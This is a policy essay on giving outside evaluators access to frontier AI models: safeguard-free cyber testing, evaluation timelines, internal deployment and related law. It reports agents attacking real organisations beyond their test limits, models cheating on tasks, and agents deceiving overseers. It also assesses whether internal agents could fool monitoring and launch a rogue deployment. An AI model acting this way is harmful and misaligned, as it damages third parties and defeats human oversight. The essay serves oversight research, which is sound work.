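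On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a capability test that shows both the value of removing safeguards and the limits of what evaluators can conclude from doing so. The test took place on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for practising attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no planted weakness. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could find and exploit an attack route by themselves.

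AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The models began on a computer with network access but no login details for the company's systems. AISI gave them the objective of recovering the scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account, and no further help.

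GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
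| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but all twelve succeeded. If the true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, twelve straight successes would occur less than 5% of the time, since 0.78^12 ≈ 0.05.

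The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no human or AI was defending the network or responding to alerts. One important Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. This probably removed a substantial part of the challenge, but it can't explain the whole result, because Sol failed on the same range, presumably with the same opening available.

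Zorz notes that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could also improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, so the models might do better or worse on a typical company's network.

The result shows how much depends on OpenAI's safeguards. Someone who defeated them completely, or who stole the weights, would have a tool that can break into a fairly well-secured network for the price of a cheap flight. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and it acknowledges that the test doesn't show how often a customer of the released GPT-6.2 Astra could do the same. The Decoder reported earlier in 2026 that open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, matched the cyber performance that the best models had reached just four months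 before. If a similar lag applies here, open-weight models will have comparable ability within months.

Removing safeguards doesn't guarantee that a test finds the limit of a model's ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by the security firm Irregular, concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings may not conflict, since Zero Energy had some of its protections off. But someone who had read only Irregular's report would probably not have expected eleven successes out of eleven. The choice of target and the length of the runs can matter as much as the version of the model.

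### Who already gets these versions

Developers already give less-restricted models to outsiders, including customers. Anthropic adds strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to Claude Fable 5.2 so that anyone can use it. Organisations in security or biomedical research can apply through two verification programmes to use Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic first gave Mythos models to cyberdefenders through Project Glasswing, and an earlier expansion of that project added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

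Anthropic also prefers the less-restricted version when it measures dangerous abilities. For two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, its *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the new model's scores only for Mythos, the less-restricted version, and gives Claude Opus 5.5's scores "without safeguards". It reports both versions of the new model on a broader test of scientific research, where Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable, the more restricted version, scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

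Anthropic lifts Mythos's safeguards only in certain areas, so it isn't a helpful-only model. At the launch of Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. Customers also have a different job from evaluators, who look for faults that the developer may not want found. Still, it is hard to argue that a qualified evaluator can't safely have a version that Anthropic sells to vetted companies. Governments may also restrict access. According to Anthropic's page, US export controls applied to Mythos 5 for a time, and the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. Evaluators outside the United States could face similar controls even when the developer is willing to give them access.

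The best comparison of what evaluators received in 2025 comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. It combined the developers' published reports with their answers to a survey:

| Developer and model | Least-restricted version it gave to outsiders | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model | Nine named, including METR, SecureBio, AISI and its US counterpart |
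| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Not named |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model | Not named |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model | A Chinese government-linked academy |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots | AISI and Apollo Research |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

This record makes evaluators' access look better than it was. Each entry gives the least-restricted version that any evaluator received, so it doesn't show whether METR, for instance, had a helpful-only GPT-5. The survey also puts helpful-only and base models in one category, although a base model can be far less capable. When a developer doesn't name its evaluators, outsiders can't ask them which versions they received.

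Of the entries from the five developers that reported outside testing, Anthropic's seems the weakest. Anthropic had made helpful-only variants of Sonnet 4.5 and used them in its own tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But AISI and Apollo were looking for misaligned behaviour such as scheming, and a snapshot with its normal training is arguably better for that.

At least a few organisations still had access to versions with safeguards removed or reduced in 2026. OpenAI (2026) confirms in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled and that Irregular tested OpenAI models with reduced safeguards. AISI also disabled some of Anthropic's safeguards when it tested Mythos 5 that summer, according to the legal news service Out-Law. AISI expects to run other developers' models on Zero Energy too, which will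 depend on those developers' cooperation.

### The risk of handing them out

One objection to testing a model without safeguards is that it is dangerous in anyone's hands, including an evaluator's. In summer 2026, AI agents caused harm by going beyond the limits of their tests, whereas the usual worry is a leak or a dishonest tester.

AISI gave several models a hacking challenge with some filters disabled, and deliberately gave them access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 recorded actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of its two actions, Sol registered accounts with outside internet services and used a GitHub access token that another agent had left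 in public view. In the other, it put a server containing attack code on the public internet, but the setup didn't work.

At Irregular, a configuration mistake connected a test that was meant to be isolated to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test.

These incidents are a serious reason to improve containment, but a weaker reason to withhold the models. AISI listed five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards, the internet access, and the lack of explicit instructions on what the agents must not do online. An evaluator can change the last two and still run the capability test. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar judgement. It announced a review of how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards, and of what it expects on isolation, monitoring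 and conditions for stopping a test, but in November it still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. The router error in Zero Energy suggests that even skilled evaluators will keep making setup mistakes, so containment shouldn't depend on a single barrier.

Monitoring by the developer could provide a second barrier, but it conflicts with the evaluator's independence. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained it within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI about it on 3 August. Someone might have intervened sooner if the developers had been watching the traffic. But a developer that can read an evaluator's prompts learns what the tests are and could prepare its next model for them. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days for safety monitoring, whereas its outside evaluators in 2025 used an interface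 that stored nothing. Anthropic is working on a possible compromise for its business customers, in which automated monitoring runs on prompts that stay in the customer's own systems. An evaluator could use the same arrangement if the alerts reach the developer without revealing the test questions.

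## Information about the model and time to test it

An evaluator who has the right version of a model can still misread the results. METR had trouble interpreting its results in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) got a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, partly because OpenAI had shared Sol's scores on other benchmarks.

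### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure for each kind of information. "Dual-use" material, such as papers on how viruses spread, is useful for both legitimate and harmful work.

| Information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded sources, dual-use topics, areas of fine-tuning and safety training | Share of dual-use material, and how much got past the filters | Detailed breakdown of the data, collection and filtering methods, controlled searches |
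| Deployment configuration | System prompt, tools and permissions | Non-public connections to tools and data, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Statements about results, including conflicting ones | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety mitigations | List of measures, known vulnerabilities, types of incident tracked | Design, thresholds and error rates of filters | Direct access to filters, safety training data, internal access rules for staff |

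**Training data** affects how an evaluator should interpret both low and high scores. If a model fails a set of virology questions and the developer removed virology papers from its training data, the model probably doesn't know the answers, and the evaluator should check how much fine-tuning it would take to teach them. If the papers were left in, sandbagging becomes a more likely explanation. A high score means less if the test questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had gone beyond the minimal level for this kind of information.

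**Deployment configuration** matters most when a model acts as an agent. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In AISI's tests that summer, where the connection was deliberate, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Transcripts from both sets of tests show a model attacking real machines, but someone who doesn't know what the model had been told can't judge whether it mistook a real company for part of the exercise.

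Being told that it is in a simulation doesn't fully excuse a model's behavior, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes both sets of incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Configuration also affects capability scores. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, the software through which Sol runs commands and edits files. If evaluators have to guess at the setup, their scores may reflect setup mistakes rather than the model's capabilities.

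**Internal evaluations** can help even if the developer discloses almost nothing about them. OpenAI once confirmed to METR only that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. For GPT-5, OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Such statements take little effort and reveal few secrets, but the evaluator has to trust them. They also can't expose a faulty test if both parties ran it, because their results would match.

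**Safety mitigations** are easy to misjudge from outside, because an evaluator can attack only the safeguards it is shown. Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later disclosed that the classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. An evaluator could have attacked the public product during those eleven months, measured the classifiers' strength correctly, and still overestimated how well Anthropic was protected. A list of where the classifiers ran would have been more useful than many more jailbreak attempts.

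### What METR learned from Anthropic's private records

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them with access to material that isn't public, and it can disagree with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

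METR then reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report, with very different amounts of information. For the section on misalignment, the reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether the evidence supports the argument, but they can't check whether the evidence is right. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

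The other review, of the risk that AI will speed up AI research, grew out of a much larger project. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

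The private version of the report gave METR a different picture from the public one. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. The public wording wasn't false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

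METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The unreleased models' scores made a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump. An outsider with only the released models' scores would have had less evidence to tell the two apart.

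Unlike an evaluator in an ordinary black-box test, METR had a great deal of information but no access to the unreleased models. It hadn't asked for that access, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access METR received exceeded its expectations.

The public could check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions seem to have mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside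 four developers. Extensive disclosure to an evaluator can make its conclusions better informed but still leave everyone else having to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. That is still an improvement if the evaluator is independent.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, but kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

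### Investigating the incidents

A developer sometimes doesn't know what its own records contain. When Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on 30 July, it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered this incident just by preparing records for an outsider, without METR having to find anything.

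Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. By 9 September Anthropic had also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR's *Updates* describes its July proposal for such work, which covers the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings.

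No team can read 481 million transcripts, so an investigator with access to them also needs to know how the developer searched them and be able to run a different search. An investigator that receives only the transcripts the developer flagged can explain the known incidents but can't find out whether there were more.

### Twenty business days

The EU Code of Practice's figure of at least 20 business days applies to most systemic risks and most evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues take the risks to be chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The methods, in their view, include attempts to break safeguards, elicitation and tests built for a particular model. They read the period as time to design, adapt and debug tests as well as run them. The word "most" allows a shorter test for a minor update, or a longer one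 when the evaluator has to invent a method.

Published figures for the time evaluators actually get are patchy. The Future of Life Institute collected most of those for 2025, and the business days below are conversions from weeks:

| Model | Reported time | Business days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI got access on 22 September, a week before release | 5 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | More than two weeks, at most three | 11–15 |
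| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | More than three weeks, at most five | 16–25 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | More than five weeks | Over 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | AISI ran its cyber-range test from 10 to 13 November | 4 |

The figures for GPT-5, Gemini and Grok are the longest continuous access that any evaluator had, so other evaluators may have had much less. The Astra figure covers a single test, and AISI may have had the model for longer. Charnock and colleagues write that no frontier developer appears to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's answer about Grok 4 contradicts this, but xAI didn't name any evaluators who could confirm its answer.

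Reporting did not obviously improve in 2026. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR lists the model versions, written reasoning and questionnaire answers it received from OpenAI, but does not say how long it had them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, far longer than any period in the table, but it was studying the company's research rather than running a test that had to finish before a release.

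### Five days and twenty days compared

Here is how an evaluator might use each period. The division is illustrative, and real evaluations overlap these stages.

| Stage | 5 business days | 20 business days |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Day 1: connect existing tests | Days 1–3: also adapt tests to the model's tools |
| First runs | Days 2–3 | Days 4–6 |
| Debugging | Day 4: fix obvious failures | Days 7–9: read transcripts, repair tasks, look for cheating |
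| Better elicitation | Day 4: try a new prompt or two | Days 10–13: try prompts, tools and fine-tuning |
| Reruns | Overnight, short tasks only | Days 14–17: main tests again, on the final version if possible |
| Writing up | Day 5 | Days 18–20 |

Suppose the evaluator uses a cyber range on which each run takes 43 hours, about the median for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. On the five-day schedule, it starts twelve runs at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and they finish at about 4 a.m. on Thursday. It then reads the transcripts and finds that a broken tool stopped the model halfway in eight of the runs. It repairs the tool by 5 p.m. that day and starts again. The new runs will finish at noon on Saturday, but the report is due on Friday. The evaluator can report only the four valid runs, or report all twelve and risk presenting a tool failure as a limit of the model.

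On the twenty-day schedule, the same discovery delays the evaluator by a few days. The evaluator can repeat the runs, see where the model now gets stuck, give it better tools and run the test a third time. Extra computers don't solve the problem on the short schedule, because each round of testing still takes 43 hours however many runs happen at once, and the evaluator learns what to change only after a round has finished.

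Cheating by models makes short testing periods a bigger problem. METR's estimate for Sol changed by a factor of more than twenty depending on whether Sol was judged to have solved tasks or exploited bugs. An evaluator with a day for debugging is unlikely to be able to make that judgement carefully across a whole set of tests. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluations of one to three weeks to find mostly obvious vulnerabilities.

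More information can make up for some lost testing time, but only if the evaluator can absorb it quickly. A system prompt or a setup guide may save a day, but thousands of pages of internal transcripts are of little use to an evaluator who must report within days.

### Objections to longer testing

Developers' main objection is delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so a four-week wait would take up roughly a fifth of the time between them. A late release also hurts users, some of whom want the new model for defensive security work. But 20 days of outside testing can delay a release by less than 20 days, because outsiders can work while the developer runs its own pre-release tests, if they get access early enough. The delay is longest when the developer brings them in only after it has finished everything else.

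Longer testing also takes up employees' time, because someone has to answer questions, fix access problems and watch for security breaches. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work, as companies in other industries do, and using common standards so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation. Anthropic's staff must have spent much longer gathering the data and checking the drafts for secrets than on METR's fifteen or so interviews, which don't sound like a heavy burden over eleven weeks. Tests through an ordinary interface should need less support.

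The most serious objection is that the model may change during the test, so evaluators could spend much of the 20 days on a version nobody will use.

Evaluators usually start on an early checkpoint and confirm the main results on the final version. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's outside testers received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of GPT-5. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI reported that it released the same version of Grok 4 that had gone through the last round of safety tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evaluators gave their initial findings to Anthropic, which tried to reproduce them and compared them with its own results on the snapshots and the final model. This is quicker than having the evaluators confirm the results themselves, but it puts the developer in charge of the last check.

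Checking whether the final version behaves differently from an earlier checkpoint can take many runs. If a checkpoint succeeds in 30% of attempts and the final version in 60%, an evaluator needs about 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ten runs of each, the evaluator will usually miss the difference. An evaluator who has reserved only a day or two for the final version should therefore concentrate on the few results that could change the decision to release.

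The developer can help by listing what it changed after the checkpoint. If it added only refusal training, the evaluator should repeat the safeguard tests first. If it added several weeks of reinforcement learning on programming, the cyber results are probably out of date, and the evaluator needs enough time to run those tests again.

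## Access during training and internal use

Four weeks of outside testing before release may come too late if the developer has already been using the model for months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally before release.

During that period, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could do damage while working as an agent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that internal models are attractive targets for thieves because they may be better than anything on sale. Competition also discourages slow and expensive precautions, such as keeping the development environment off the internet. Staff often work with helpful-only versions, and an employee with the right permissions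 could rewrite a system prompt to point an agent at a harmful goal. An internal agent may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. The harm can also reach outsiders, as it did in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real company's systems during a test.

### When evaluators could get access

Suppose a developer trains a model from January to April, gives it to its own engineers in May and releases it in August.

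An evaluator with access to checkpoints could test the model during training, while the developer can still change or stop the run. Comparing checkpoints could also show how fast a dangerous ability is growing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working on site could examine the training itself, including the integrity of the data and the design of reinforcement learning tasks.

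Access at the start of internal use would let the evaluator test the version that staff are about to rely on, with the tools and permissions they plan to give it. A bad result could still delay that use. But the start is hard to date, because a few researchers try the model first, then a whole team, and eventually the company depends on it. Kwon and Casper point out that there may never be a moment that clearly counts as deployment.

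With periodic access, nobody has to identify that moment. On a set date, say 1 June, the evaluator asks for the company's most capable model, whatever its stage of development. This also covers models the company never intends to release.

### METR's pilot in four companies

In early 2026 METR tried the periodic approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited written reasoning). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May.

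METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was cheap to check, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.
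- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and an agent could in principle disable or fool it.

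METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

Some of the evidence was available only from inside the companies. METR learned enough about the models' architecture to conclude that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the written reasoning to look readable. Both facts made it more likely that someone reading an agent's reasoning would notice a plot. But Claude Mythos 5.2 depends less on written reasoning than earlier Claude models did, so this part of the assessment may be out of date.

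Surveys are a poor substitute for such access. In a separate study between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked a convenience sample of 349 technical workers, 37% of them academics or PhD students, how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median estimate was 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the question's wording, and 3 times the speed. METR suspects that people overstate such gains and would like to see the survey repeated inside the major AI companies.

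In the pilot, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, for notice only. None had a right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considers a real improvement on some earlier agreements. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that, except where noted, it had redacted nothing important to those conclusions.

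METR acknowledges that a company could leave the pilot any time before it approved its information for publication, without the public knowing it had taken part. METR also says that its dependence on good relations with the companies influenced the pilot's design and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers will therefore struggle to tell which company's monitoring was weakest, which is presumably the first thing a regulator would want to know.

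METR staff have also spent weeks inside Anthropic and OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor internal agents. METR thinks periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment risks than testing one model at release. The pilot supports this, at least for willing companies. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026, but as of early December its website listed no second report.

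### Does EU law cover a model that nobody sells?

The AI Act doesn't clearly say whether it applies to a model that only its developer uses. It covers AI *systems* once a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. For general-purpose *models*, the article on scope mentions only placing on the market.

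Pistillo considers Recital 97 the most persuasive way around this. The recitals are explanatory text that courts can use to interpret the Act. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers normally do this with internal agents, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work.

But the same recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing something to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. An agent that writes much of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe would seem to meet that test, but one that only helps to design next year's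 model might not, even though it could well be more dangerous.

Developers could also rely on exceptions for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Another provision exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this provision narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats laboratory research differently from product development. On his reading, it would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study it, but not an agent that speeds up commercial AI development.

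The geographic reach of these rules is also uncertain. The main provisions refer to use in the EU or on its market, so a US company might try to avoid them by keeping a model away from its European staff. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions.

The rules are clearer for a model intended for the market. According to PPC Land, the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice promise to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that lifecycle, and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the compute threshold or it becomes known that the model will reach it. The Commission may therefore hear about a model long before its release.

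These duties alone don't let an outsider examine anything. Kwon and Casper add that the Code requires a detailed Model Report only when a developer places a model on the market, so for a purely internal model regulators would mainly see the developer's high-level safety framework. But if such a model legally counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, the detailed report should be due as well. The Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 presumably also depends on whether the model counts as placed on the market.

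### Internal use in US law

Laws in California and New York mention internal use but give outsiders little to examine. In both states, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must also review its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Mayer Brown (2025) notes that California's frameworks must also cover how developers protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders.

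Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether the word refers to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how much the company relies on its output. A developer could let fifty engineers work with a model for two months and claim that it was only testing.

California requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A California Assembly committee recorded that late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. New York has a similar requirement. It also requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. In both states, officials receive the company's own summary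 without the data behind it, and the laws provide no independent way to check it.

Illinois has a framework similar to California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The annual audit in Illinois could let an outsider see a company's records on internal use, but it examines controls and compliance rather than testing an unreleased model.

A Massachusetts proposal goes further. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) contains an amendment that Senator Rush offered in July to an economic development bill. It would require a large developer to publish a risk report covering any internal model whose capabilities "materially exceed" those of every model it has released. The developer would have to renew the report at least every 180 days. An outside evaluator would also have to assess the developer's models at least every 120 days, with access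 to the most capable ones.

The amendment doesn't define "materially exceed", so a developer could leave a somewhat better internal model out of its risk report by calling the difference immaterial. The evaluation clause is better drafted than the reporting clause in this respect, because the evaluator's right of access doesn't depend on that phrase and "most capable" seems to include unreleased models.

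A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would let officials request code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that the bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, would have no effect on a model the company never releases.

### Objections to earlier access

The complaint that unfinished models give misleading results is fair for checkpoints from the middle of training. A low score in March is weak evidence of what the model will be able to do in May. A high score is more useful, because it gives the developer a reason to tighten security before the model improves further. The objection is much weaker once staff rely on a model, because the version they use could already be stolen, even though it may differ from the eventual product.

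Constant access could also burden research. Developers train many experimental variants, and calling in an evaluator for each would make no sense. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly designed rule could discourage useful experiments, and that compliance becomes more burdensome as oversight intensifies. Periodic access reduces this burden because one assessment covers the whole company. It still takes work, and METR thanks staff at all four companies for their substantial effort on a process that had no template.

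The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. An unreleased model can reveal a company's direction to competitors, and foreign intelligence services may want it too. METR limits information about such models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who use code names (METR, 2026). But each additional evaluator gives attackers another possible target. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the developer's premises should reduce this risk, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* predicts that some developers would grant deeper access there.

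### Events or fixed intervals

A law can require access after a specific event or a set period. The EU Code requires developers to update their own reports after certain events, such as when a model gets additional tools or more computing power to run on. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outside evaluators the deepest level of access, for more than 20 business days, to models with significant jumps in capability, which would focus effort on models whose risk has changed.

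The weakness is that the developer usually decides whether the event has happened. Kwon and Casper describe a system assessed in January that its developer fine-tunes every day and connects to more and more tools through February. By March it may be far more capable, yet no single change was large enough to require a new assessment.

Fixed intervals remove that discretion, but a company can start using a model internally and release it between two visits. Suppose an evaluator visits every T days and a model stays internal for L days, where L is at most T. If internal use begins at a random point in the schedule, the chance of a visit before release is L/T, and the average wait for the next visit is T/2. Pistillo cites a finding from METR's pilot that the companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, so 60 days is a reasonable value of L to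 try.

| Time between visits | Average wait | Chance of catching a model that is internal for 60 days | For 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 67% | 100% |
| 120 days | 60 days | 50% | 100% |
| 180 days | 90 days | 33% | 100% |

On these assumptions, evaluations every 120 days, the longest gap that Massachusetts would allow, would miss half of the models that spend 60 days in internal use. A developer that knew the evaluation dates could raise that share by starting internal use of each model just after an evaluation. The table also leaves out the time that testing takes.

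Kwon and Casper discuss requiring the assessment once a model's cumulative inference compute, the total computation a company has used to run it internally, passes a set amount. This trigger is harder to evade than a test of "extensive" use, and it limits how much a company can run a model before anyone examines it. But it is a poor measure of risk, because a thousand employees drafting emails could use more computation than one agent with access to the training code. Triggers based on what a model does, such as handling sensitive infrastructure, track risk more closely but rely on the company to report honestly.

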